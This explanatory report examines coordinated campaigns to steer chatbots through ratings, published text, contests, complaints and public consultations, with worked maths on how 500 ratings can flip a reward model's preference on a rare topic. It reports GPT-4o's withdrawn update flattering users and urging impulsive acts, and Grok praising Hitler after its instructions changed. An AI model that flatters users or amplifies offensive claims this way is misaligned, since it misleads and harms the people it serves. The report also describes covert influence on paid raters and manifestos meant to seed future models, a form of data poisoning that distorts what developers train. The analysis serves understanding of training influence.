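# Coordinated good-faith campaigns to steer AI models through feedback and public text

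## What is a good-faith campaign to steer a model, and what can it act on?

In April 2026, Constance Li of Sentient Futures advised the audience of an online discussion about animals and AI to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's answers. The written version, in UNCHAINEDTV's *AI & Animals* (2026), advises giving a thumbs up when ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes something sympathetic to animals, and a thumbs down when one of them treats animals with indifference.

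Viewers who act on that advice together, and mean it, form a good-faith campaign, a coordinated effort by real people to move an AI model toward values they sincerely hold. The model is the trained program behind the chatbot. A campaign can act on it through any feedback channel, which is any route through which outsiders' ratings, conversations, text or comments can affect the model's training or design. Computer scientists study a wider class of such efforts, called algorithmic collective action, in which users jointly change the data they supply so that a system trained on it behaves as they want. *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives* (Karan, 2025) gives the examples of Taylor Swift fans who organise to promote new versions of songs, artists who put disruptive watermarks in their own work, and people who post positive articles about themselves so that chatbots will associate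 their names with good things. Unlike that last group, participants in a good-faith campaign must care what values the model ends up with, and they may lobby the company as well as change its data.

People arguing about these campaigns often conflate four properties. A campaign is sincere if its participants believe in its aim, authentic if each account belongs to a real, separate person, coordinated if several people act on a shared plan, and open if the participants say publicly what they are doing.

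Sincerity, authenticity, coordination and openness can each occur without the other three. Someone who cares about hens and secretly opens five accounts, without help, to rate the same answer five times is only sincere. (The extra accounts are sockpuppets, which are accounts that one person or organization runs and presents as separate people.) A bored user who gives a good answer a single thumbs down from his only account is only authentic. Employees of a marketing firm who work through a script from hundreds of invented accounts, for a client whose views they don't share and whose name they don't disclose, are only coordinated. A prankster who announces on a forum that he votes from twenty accounts for fun is only open.

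A good-faith campaign is by definition sincere, authentic and coordinated, and it may or may not be open. Li spoke on a public stream, but an organiser could give the same advice in a private group chat, and the developer would receive the same clicks. A developer also cannot easily identify the other three properties from its records. Logs of five sockpuppets can look much like logs of five friends who agreed to act together, and neither would show whether the feedback was sincere.

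### Where outsiders' input enters training

A chat model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. As the model processes more text, training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until "right" and "around" become likely continuations.

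The first stage, pretraining, uses general text, much of it from the web, and is the stage most open to outsiders. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses freely accessible pages, including public blogs and forum posts, so anyone who can publish can offer material. The company then filters out spam, hate speech, adult content and sites that compile personal information, and takes steps to remove duplicates. A group that posts one essay on a thousand sites may therefore contribute little more than one essay. It also competes with everyone else who writes, including groups with other aims. Karan describes the training set as each group's altered data plus all the unaltered data. In his experiments, two groups modified their résumés to steer the same classifier, and some combinations of strategies left the groups worse off than if each had acted alone.

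Many developers continue training on a smaller body of selected, higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. Outsiders cannot give feedback through a button at this stage. Their writing is included only if a developer chooses it, and the developer may prefer to generate its own. In experiments described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, which makes Claude, trained base models (models that have not yet become assistants) on documents written by other language models. The researchers then added a small set of chat transcripts to accustom the model to conversation.

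Post-training uses examples and preferences to turn the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a faulty update that spring. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers.

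Some of those scores come from human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024, *Constraining Participation*). These choices, along with thumbs up and thumbs down, are called preference data. People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so the developer uses the preference data to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer. Its scores are used in place of the missing human ratings.

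That substitution gives a campaign hope of influencing the model. The philosopher Peter Singer, who took part in the same discussion as Li, said that most chatbots respond with recipes when asked what one can do with a chicken. If many recorded choices favour an answer that also mentions keeping the bird, the reward model may score animal-friendly answers higher on questions that no rater saw. But it may just as easily learn to favour something else the preferred answers had in common, such as their length or warmth.

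Ordinary users' clicks on feedback buttons are sometimes used to train models. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI combined feedback on false statements from ChatGPT's buttons with other labelled comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less likely to make things up than its predecessor. The faulty April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Users' conversations are also a source of training material, even when nobody rates them.

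But the public shares this channel with professionals. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to judge ChatGPT's replies to real users' prompts. Following an instruction guide, a contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several candidate replies. Among other things, the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review, and Google's reviewers write improved answers as well as grading the originals. An outsider can take part in this kind of review only by taking the job, and must then rate by the company's criteria. Part of the work is also now automated. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human data was the only workable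 source of good feedback when RLHF began, but that this changed as models improved, because synthetic data is far cheaper. Professional reviews and synthetic data can each dilute the public's feedback.

The feedback buttons are poorly suited to group action. Using a survey of 526 people in May 2023 and a close look at ChatGPT's interface at the time, Cooper and Zafiroglu concluded that its feedback features encourage quick, individual, one-way comments on performance and discourage collective input or discussion among users. People who want to coordinate their ratings have to organise elsewhere, such as on a video stream or a mailing list, so the developer sees the ratings but not the discussion that led to them.

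### Weights, decisions and search results

Several channels, including public leaderboards, bypass the training data and influence the people who decide what to train. On the site that began as Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site ranks the models by the votes. A developer that wants a high rank has a reason to release the version voters prefer, and it can train on the votes if it obtains them. Advocates can also create their own rankings. For example, a group named Compassion Aligned Machine Learning publishes one that compares models by their concern for animals.

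Consultations give outsiders a say in the written principles behind a model. Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from a research project that had asked the public for principles, and added it to the document that guided its Claude 3 models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the current version of that document, *Claude's Constitution*, as directly shaping Claude's behaviour. They thank external reviewers for their feedback and expect to keep revising the text. Since Anthropic aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with the constitution, a group that gets one sentence into it may achieve more than a group that collects many feedback clicks.

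Complaints can work faster than either. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday its staff had concluded, partly from user feedback, that the model was far too eager to please. That night they edited the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Neither change required new training. Li recommended that her audience do something similar on a smaller scale, by finding a prompt that leads a chatbot to recommend harming an animal and showing it to the company, which probably overlooked the case.

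A campaign might change a model's weights or a company's decisions. The weights carry a learned tendency into every conversation with that model until the developer retrains or replaces it. A decision about a release, a system prompt or a written principle is easier to change, since staff can make it in an afternoon and reverse it the next day. A single thumbs-up can affect both. OpenAI used these clicks as a reward signal and also counted them in the trial it ran with a small share of users before the April release. It went ahead despite the unease of some expert testers because the users in the trial had reacted well.

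Live web search is a third case, easily mistaken for the first. Many chatbots can look pages up while answering; Gemini, for instance, bases some of its responses on Google Search results. A group that gets a page to the top of those results may change the chatbot's answer the same day, but the model's weights stay the same, and the old answer returns when the chatbot doesn't search. Li suggested that writers check whether their articles can reach AI models by asking ChatGPT or Claude to read the page out. Passing that test shows that the chatbot can fetch the page on request, but not whether a training crawler ever collected the article or whether it survived the filters.

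### What developers disclose about chats and ratings

By September 2026, most major chatbots trained on consumers' conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). OpenAI may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Google trains on Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying answers). Anthropic asks users whether they will allow training on their chats (*Is my data used for model training?*), and separately reserves the right to use conversations it has flagged for safety review.

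Companies' policies on training with user conversations differ between consumer and business products, rather than between free and paid plans. Anthropic applies the same consumer terms to its free plan and its paid Pro and Max plans, while OpenAI by default does not train on anything from its business customers. Li told her audience that companies generally do not train on the conversations of people who pay, which is mistaken for individual subscriptions.

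A rating can bypass these settings. If a ChatGPT user has opted out but then gives a response a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. In the equivalent case, Google collects the feedback along with up to 24 hours of the user's earlier chats, has specially trained teams review it, and may keep it for three years. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it; Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?* describes much the same treatment for feedback from commercial products. Someone who argues with a chatbot at length about animal suffering and then rates a response therefore submits the argument along with the rating. Anthropic also removes the link to the user's identity before it uses the feedback, which protects privacy but may make it harder to notice later that forty ratings came from one person.

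The EU's AI Act has led to a little more disclosure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and that the official template includes questions about user data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company trained on user interactions, and it names the thumbs buttons as a source. It puts the text in the training set at more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but gives no quantity for user data. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that researchers at Trinity College Dublin found such summaries vague and incomplete, and in a preliminary count could find none for 46 models.

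The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google establish that the companies may use a rating, but not that any particular rating had an effect. The companies do not state there how many ratings they use in training, how many they discard, or how they screen for coordinated rating. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the relative weights of its reward signals shape how a model behaves, but it did not publish those weights. It also acknowledged that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped push GPT-4o toward flattery.

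## Who has organised such campaigns, and what came of them?

In the April 2026 discussion, the host, Jane Velez-Mitchell, asked Constance Li whether writing "animals have feelings" into a prompt would teach a chatbot anything. Li doubted that it would change how the model treated other users. She recommended using the thumbs buttons instead, because companies look at the ratings to learn how to please people. Her advice took up only a few sentences, and she did not set a target, choose a question for everyone to ask or suggest a way to count participants. UnchainedTV went further in its written summary, promising that such small actions can reverberate through AI systems, but it did not report how many viewers acted on the advice or any resulting change in a model.

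The speakers also wanted different things. Velez-Mitchell hoped to train AI to be a vegan animal-rights activist. Li worried that a chatbot that answered a question about making a leather handbag with a lecture on veganism would drive ordinary users away. Someone following the written advice could reward either that lecture or a much milder answer, and the two ratings would push a model in different directions. The speakers differed on tactics too. Singer suggested telling companies that you are leaving them for Claude, while Li and Aditya Karanam of Animal Ethics, which made the film under discussion, stopped short of recommending protests.

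Karanam did point to one success, Anthropic's inclusion of concern for animal welfare in Claude's constitution. He didn't say what had persuaded the company. Li believed many AI companies already cared about animals, so advocates may have had little to do with it.

### Stories and essays for future models

Li also urged the audience to enter a writing contest. If a company put an AI system in charge of a factory farm, she reasoned, the system's training data would have contained almost nothing about how an AI should behave there, and some research suggests that models imitate what AIs do in stories. Campaigners use the word "hyperstition" for the idea that a story can help bring about what it describes.

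Sentient Futures and Compassion Aligned Machine Learning have built a website that produces such stories on request. A visitor types a prompt about animal welfare or digital minds, without logging in, and a language model writes an essay or short story in which AI systems protect non-human beings. The software varies the style, setting and species to keep the texts from being too similar, then corrects common faults of machine-written prose. Finally, it scores each text by running it through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The organisers identified a pattern in those numbers that they associate with compassion, and a probe measures how strongly each text produces it.

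The organisers offered $5,000 in prizes for the highest-scoring pieces. This rewards whatever raises the score, which may not be good writing or sound moral reasoning. The organisers do, however, describe the probe as a supplement to human judgement.

They openly plan to compile the best texts into packets and offer these to AI companies for midtraining, so a developer can read a packet, know who made it and turn it down. An early product is Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures' *Selected Stories*, a dataset of the six prize-winning entries from their Hyperstition for Good competition. Anyone who wanted access before June 1, 2026 had to promise to keep the dataset confidential until then and to use it only for research, evaluation, fine-tuning or alignment work. The hosting site counted 21 downloads in a month but did not record whether AI company staff or curious visitors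 made them.

A separate contest, Hyperstition for Animals' *Writing Competition*, offered $100 for each of the ten best essays submitted by April 30, 2026. The organisers, whom the site does not name, accepted only human writing, allowed unlimited entries, and promised to publish every essay. They spoke of "flooding the open web" with arguments for considering animals, and told entrants that AI models would absorb their words.

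Li was more careful and told viewers that each company filters its training data by unpublished methods, and that the filters remove propaganda and text clearly written by another AI. The contest's ban on AI writing might help essays pass the filter for AI text, but a developer could still regard many essays on one theme as propaganda and remove them. The essays would also be a tiny share of the data. If a model were trained on ten trillion words, a thousand essays of 2,000 words each would make up one part in five million.

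People worried about AI turning against humans have produced a much larger collection. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron announced that his project, Hyperstition AI, had finished 5,000 machine-written novels. They retell well-known plots with a benevolent AI added. In one, Huckleberry Finn has an AI companion that stays helpful and harmless to the end. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested about two hundred plots, but most gave too little structure for a model to follow. Aaron took the rest from chatbot-written summaries of popular public-domain fiction (about 2,000) and a collection called WikiPlots (3,000). He borrowed plots because he found that models writing fiction don't stop where they should.

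Aaron put the novels online and invited people to experiment with them. He wrote that some employees of AI companies had already begun, hoping to quickly disprove the hyperstition hypothesis, but he reported no result. He next planned a billion tokens of stories about a kindly being, represented by a symbol, that obeys Anthropic's constitution under pressure. Geodesic Research would fine-tune a model on the stories and then state in the system prompt that the model is this being. Aaron did not really expect the experiment to work, but thought it cheap enough to try.

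A reader pointed out that Aaron's symbol was already popular with "spiralists", people who post mystical texts written with chatbots. A model trained on spiralist posts containing the symbol might have associated Aaron's stories with those posts, so the team first had to switch to the letters XXF.

The spiralists are trying to influence future models. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes their activity, based on a review of hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. From April 2025, many users, mostly of GPT-4o, announced that their chatbot had awakened as a persona with a name and a mission. They posted "seeds", which are prompts meant to call up similar personas, and "spores", which are files for restoring a particular persona later. They also posted long manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to get spiralist ideas into the training data of the next generation of models.

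It is hard to say whether this is a good-faith campaign. The users seem to believe in their personas, but chatbots wrote most of the text, and eventually almost every comment on some accounts. The users seem to copy one another without a central organiser. The author tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and got a similar persona about half the time. But a seed works inside the conversation where someone pastes it, so those trials do not show that the manifestos have changed any model's weights. The author also went looking for such accounts, so the search does not show how common they are. Moderators of general forums quickly removed the posts, which often led the users to start their own forums.

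### An appeal to paid raters

One advocate of AI safety has proposed approaching the people who are paid to rate AI models' answers. In a hypothetical example, a rater called Maria must choose between two replies to a writer who asks how a virus could realistically spread through air conditioning. One reply is cautious and vague, while the other explains the airflow and cites real cases. No instruction guide can anticipate every such choice, so the raters' own judgement affects what the model learns.

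There are too few safety advocates to fill many rating jobs, so the proposal relies on advertising. Advertisers would use web-tracking data to find people interested in annotation work and place ads on the forums that raters visit. The ads would link to short guides on topics like handling dangerous information and spotting subtle bias. Companies that train raters might help distribute the guides.

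The proposal was a pitch to funders. Its author admitted that nobody could easily verify a change in the raters' behaviour, that employers might object, and that raters might see the ads as ideological interference. As a remedy, the author suggested presenting the guides in professional terms, as a matter of shared responsibility for safe AI. The guides would be public, but if the plan worked, the developer would receive the altered ratings as ordinary work by its own contractors, with nothing to connect them to the ads.

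### #Keep4o

The largest of these campaigns began as a customer protest. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o was the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn that spring. Many users complained on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying users and called its sudden removal a mistake.

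On X, the protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between August 6 and 14. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user mourned an "emotional support cryptid" named Hugh, and another had lost a partner in a creative business. Users' rights came up in 28 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15 percent of the others. Lai warns that people write for an audience on social media and may exaggerate their grief, but their reasons varied enough that they seem unlikely to have followed a single script.

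Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts that used the hashtag up to the end of March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, about one for every 110,000 of the 700 million weekly ChatGPT users that Platformer reported in August 2025.

Wu found an explicit demand in 27,560 of the posts. In 46 percent of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42 percent they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in 21 percent they objected to changes in how the model behaved. (A post could contain several demands.) A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far published only partial checks of its accuracy, so the percentages are approximate. They suggest that the campaign was only partly an effort to change a model's values. Most participants wanted to keep a model or have a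 say in what happened to it, while those who objected to new safety mechanisms and to the model's stiffer manner were arguing about how it should treat people.

The protesters do not appear to have organised a rating drive, and neither study describes one. Wu's category for collective action covers circulating petitions, community action and keeping the issue visible. In one petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, protesters complained that OpenAI was passing GPT-4o users' messages to GPT-5. OpenAI had confirmed in September 2025 that it did this for sensitive and emotional conversations. Individual users may well have given GPT-5 a thumbs down, and private groups may have encouraged it.

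OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them were trying to build their own substitutes with the version that OpenAI still sold to software developers.

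The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) demanded continued access to GPT-4o, the public release of its weights, and an apology. It reported a survey of 604 people, advertised an archive of more than a thousand testimonials, appealed to the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee, and threatened mass subscription cancellations. It did not ask anyone to rate answers. The movement also objected to OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent for the share of users choosing GPT-4o, because most of the users counted were on the free plan and could not select the model. The share would indeed be larger among paying users.

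The movement was less careful with Lai's figures. It concluded that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance, but Lai had compared the wording of posts that already carried the hashtag, which cannot show who joins. The press release also reported that rights-based protest had soared to 51.6 percent when users lost their choice. That figure comes from the 31 posts with the most strongly coercive language, 16 of which mentioned rights.

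OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule but let business customers keep using it in their custom chatbots until April 3. The campaign had kept the model available for about six more months.

The campaign may also have influenced GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and listed improvements in personality, more help with creative ideas, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Such settings might need no new training, and OpenAI did not say which of the changes, if any, came from training on user data. The movement said that users found GPT-5.1 colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, a month after GPT-4o. In its notes on a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI again credited user feedback for changes in tone but did not mention GPT-4o.

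### South Korea's corrections and Musk's request

South Koreans have campaigned for years over the information people get from computers about Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims as Takeshima. In 2022, when people asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, who owned Dokdo, it directed them to a website with arguments that the islets were not Korean. VANK, a private organisation that trains young Koreans as online diplomats, and other users protested. The Asia Economy reporter Park wrote that Siri then began to reply that South Korea exercises sovereignty there.

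Naver, the country's leading web portal, had a similar problem in October 2025, when an AI answer listed Dokdo as Japanese territory based on material from Japan's foreign ministry. The Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo* reports that Naver corrected the answer immediately after Seo Kyoung-duk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University, complained.

Seo has had less success with foreign chatbots. The Asia Business Daily's *Asked ChatGPT "Whose land is Dokdo?"* reports that he emailed OpenAI in protest in January 2024 because ChatGPT called the islets disputed. Almost two years later, he said that most AI systems developed abroad still called them disputed. Siri and Naver had each relied on a particular web page, which staff could replace, but ChatGPT's answer may reflect many texts. A developer outside Korea may also consider "disputed" an accurate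 description.

Government bodies have since organised campaigns too, mostly about facts. The Asia Business Daily's *Correcting Inaccurate Historical Information in Generative AI* describes a contest that South Korea's heritage agency held in July and August 2025. Students had to find mistakes, such as crediting the Korean alphabet to King Sejo instead of King Sejong, correct them by "training the AI directly", and submit a picture of the improved answer. But a chatbot usually sticks to a correction for the rest of a conversation because the correction is part of the text it is continuing, so the picture shows only that the correction worked in that conversation. Another student who asks the same question the next day will probably get the wrong answer again, unless the developer has trained the model on the first student's chat by then.

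A later programme relied on published material. In 2026, a state heritage institute and VANK enlisted 76 teenagers and young adults as "AI Cultural Heritage Ambassadors". They searched for errors, such as a picture of a palace fountain that looked like a pond at a different palace, and produced corrective content for the internet. The Asia Business Daily's *Deoksugung Fountain Mistaken for Changdeokgung Pond?* reports how many participants the institute honoured, but no change in any AI system. The newspaper forbids AI training on the article's text in a notice printed below it.

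For a month from December 22, 2025, South Korea's science ministry invited citizens to post chatbots' errors under the hashtag #AIFactCheck, and offered 200 gift certificates by lottery. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Report 'AI Lies' and Receive a Gift Certificate* (2025), the country's AI safety institute would check each report with experts, test whether the error recurred, and send a recommendation to the chatbot's developer. The test screens out one-off mistakes, and the expert check means that a false complaint gains nothing from being popular. It is not known how the companies responded to the recommendations.

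On June 21, 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, asked users of X to post statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", for use in training. He had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he also had a much larger plan, in which Grok would rewrite its own training material, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and xAI would then retrain the model on the result.

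Many of the replies were false. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports replies claiming that second-hand smoke does not exist and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios found replies denying the Holocaust. Some posters presumably believed what they wrote, so a developer that invites sincere statements still has to check whether they are true.

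Soon afterwards Grok's answers moved to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that it told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. On July 8 it praised Hitler. The replies to Musk were not the only possible cause, because xAI had also changed Grok's system prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. An expert quoted by Fortune attributed the political shift to the new instructions. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said that it had experimented with removing parts of Grok's instructions and traced the July 8 posts to a few lines, including one about not being afraid to offend. This is the company's own account, but the timing fits. Czopek notes that Grok is trained partly on posts from X, so the replies may have entered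 a later training set, though there is no evidence that xAI used them.

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative, got further on his own, by suing Meta for defamation after its AI falsely accused him of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In the settlement, according to Platformer, Meta agreed that he would advise it on removing political bias from its AI tools.

### What the cases share

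Most of these organisers worked in public, and several offered prizes. The documented cases probably make such campaigns look more open than they are, because a group that coordinates its ratings in a private chat leaves no press release or contest page.

The organisers also reported their effort, such as the numbers of novels, testimonials and ambassadors, more often than its effect. None of them compared a model trained with their contribution to one trained without it, though Aaron's planned experiment with Geodesic comes closest to doing so. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a campaign caused an improvement. Singer thought that Claude's answer to the question about the chicken had become slightly better over two or three years, but in that time Anthropic had also released several new models and written animal welfare into the constitution.

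When a clear change followed a campaign, company staff had decided to make it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o, Naver corrected an answer, and Apple changed Siri's reply. Nobody has shown that Li's advice on ratings, the animal-writing contests, Aaron's novels, the Korean ambassadors' content, the replies to Musk or the spiralists' manifestos changed what any model learned in training. OpenAI made the strongest claim of influence on later models, in a statement about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 that refers to what users told the company but not to ratings.

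## How far can user ratings move a model?

The effect of a thumbs-up depends mostly on how many other people have rated similar answers and how much weight the developer gives ratings relative to its other training goals. A small campaign can therefore have a strong effect on an obscure subject, where few other people leave ratings. If the developer ignores a campaign's ratings, they may have no effect, however many there are.

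### From a click to a changed model

Reward models that learn from comparisons usually rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer a score, r, and gives the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The difference can also be calculated from the probabilities, because it equals A's log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's.

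Training a reward model starts from more or less arbitrary scores and goes through the recorded choices. Each choice raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, and the change is larger when the current scores made that choice look less likely. The changes balance out when the predicted probability of each answer matches the share of people who chose it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. It also warns that the formula, though useful because it is simple to fit, leaves out much of what makes preferences vary. If raters split 60 to 40 between two answers on principle, the reward model learns only a mild preference for the majority's answer.

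A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two, but a developer can still use it by training a model to predict how likely an answer is to receive one. The developer then adds this predicted score to its other reward signals, each multiplied by a weight, and trains the chatbot to write answers with a high total. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot close to the version it started from. In theory, ignoring the other signals, a fully trained chatbot's odds of writing answer B instead of answer A are its starting odds multiplied by e^(w(r_B − r_A)/β). Here r_A and r_B are the answers' predicted scores, and the developer sets both w, the weight on ratings, and β, the strength of the penalty.

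### Five hundred ratings on a rare topic

Suppose people occasionally ask a chatbot what to do with a hen that has stopped laying. Answer A suggests making her into soup, and answer B suggests keeping her. In 1,000 ordinary ratings, 60 percent favour A, so B's log-odds are ln(400/600), or −0.41. A campaign then adds 500 ratings, all for B. B now has 900 of the 1,500 ratings, or 60 percent, so its log-odds are +0.41. The reward model will now score B above A by as much as it previously scored B below A.

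If the developer holds a million ratings on all topics, the campaign's 500 ratings are only 0.05 percent of them, and nobody watching the total would notice. The same 500 ratings have very little effect on a common topic. The table assumes that ordinary raters always favour A by 60 to 40.

| Ordinary ratings on the topic | B's share after the campaign | B's log-odds after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
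| 1,000 | 60.0% | +0.41 |
| 10,000 | 42.9% | −0.29 |
| 100,000 | 40.3% | −0.39 |

The campaign needs a fifth as many ratings as ordinary users have given on the topic to produce a tie, and half as many to reach 60 percent. Reaching 60 percent therefore takes 500 ratings for the hen, but 50,000 for a question with 100,000 ordinary ratings.

The campaign's effect on the chatbot's answers depends on w and β. If w equals β, training on the scores from after the campaign instead of those from before it multiplies the chatbot's odds of suggesting that the hen be kept by 2.25. If w is a tenth of β, the odds rise by only 8 percent, and if w is ten times β, they rise more than 3,000-fold.

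The example simplifies in two ways. A real reward model scores every topic with the same network, so ratings of answers about ducks and dogs also affect the scores for answers about the hen. Those ratings may dilute the campaign, or the shared network may carry its influence to questions the campaigners never asked. The example also ignores people who have a preference but don't rate, and campaigners rate far more often than other people do. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a positive click as the joint result of liking an answer and bothering to respond, and corrections for turnout depend on separating the two.

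### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings that nobody has organised can also change a chatbot's character. OpenAI said the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI attributes the problem largely to how its reward signals were weighted. The update combined the new thumbs signal with other changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably increased the flattery because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and its general tests showed good results.

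In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. With so many potential raters, a slight preference for agreement that most of them share can easily outweigh a campaign the size of #Keep4o, which involved about 6,000 accounts.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier research that also attributes flattery to preference data favouring agreeable answers. It adds that it is often unclear whether the learned scores, the training method or their combination strengthens the flattery.

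### Meta's experiments with hearts and thumbs

Meta, unlike OpenAI, has published a comparison of models trained with different weights on user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta AI can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a small model to predict which messages would receive one. They then trained three versions of a larger model, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

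Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. A weight of 0.1 increased the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, from about 10 per 10,000 messages to 11. A weight of 0.3 increased it by 28 percent, to 13 per 10,000.

The most visible change was that the models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one. Training also rewarded saying goodbye, because users often give a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, and their share of all messages rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

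A modest weight on reactions can therefore change a commercial model measurably. Training ran for roughly 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, so even a rare subject that made up one prompt in a thousand would have come up about 1,300 times. The researchers also did little to keep out unwelcome reactions. They tried filtering out reactions that punished the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, but saw little benefit and relied on the safety reward instead. However, the models learned more about manner than values from the hearts. The model that predicted hearts was poor even at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and a campaign for animals would have to convey something subtler through the same click.

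Meta used ratings more cautiously for the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, which learned mainly from the judgements of trained annotators. The researchers concluded that predicted thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because users tend not to press thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, and tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is often exchanging pleasantries. Meta used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers for a training set.

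The failure of the twelfth version contributed to that decision. A reward model based on user traffic scored it above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, but engagement depth fell 2.9 percent in a live test. To keep its training data varied, Meta also discards prompts that closely resemble others when it selects conversations, and it caps each character's share at 3 percent. A group that asked the same question 500 times would probably lose most of its copies.

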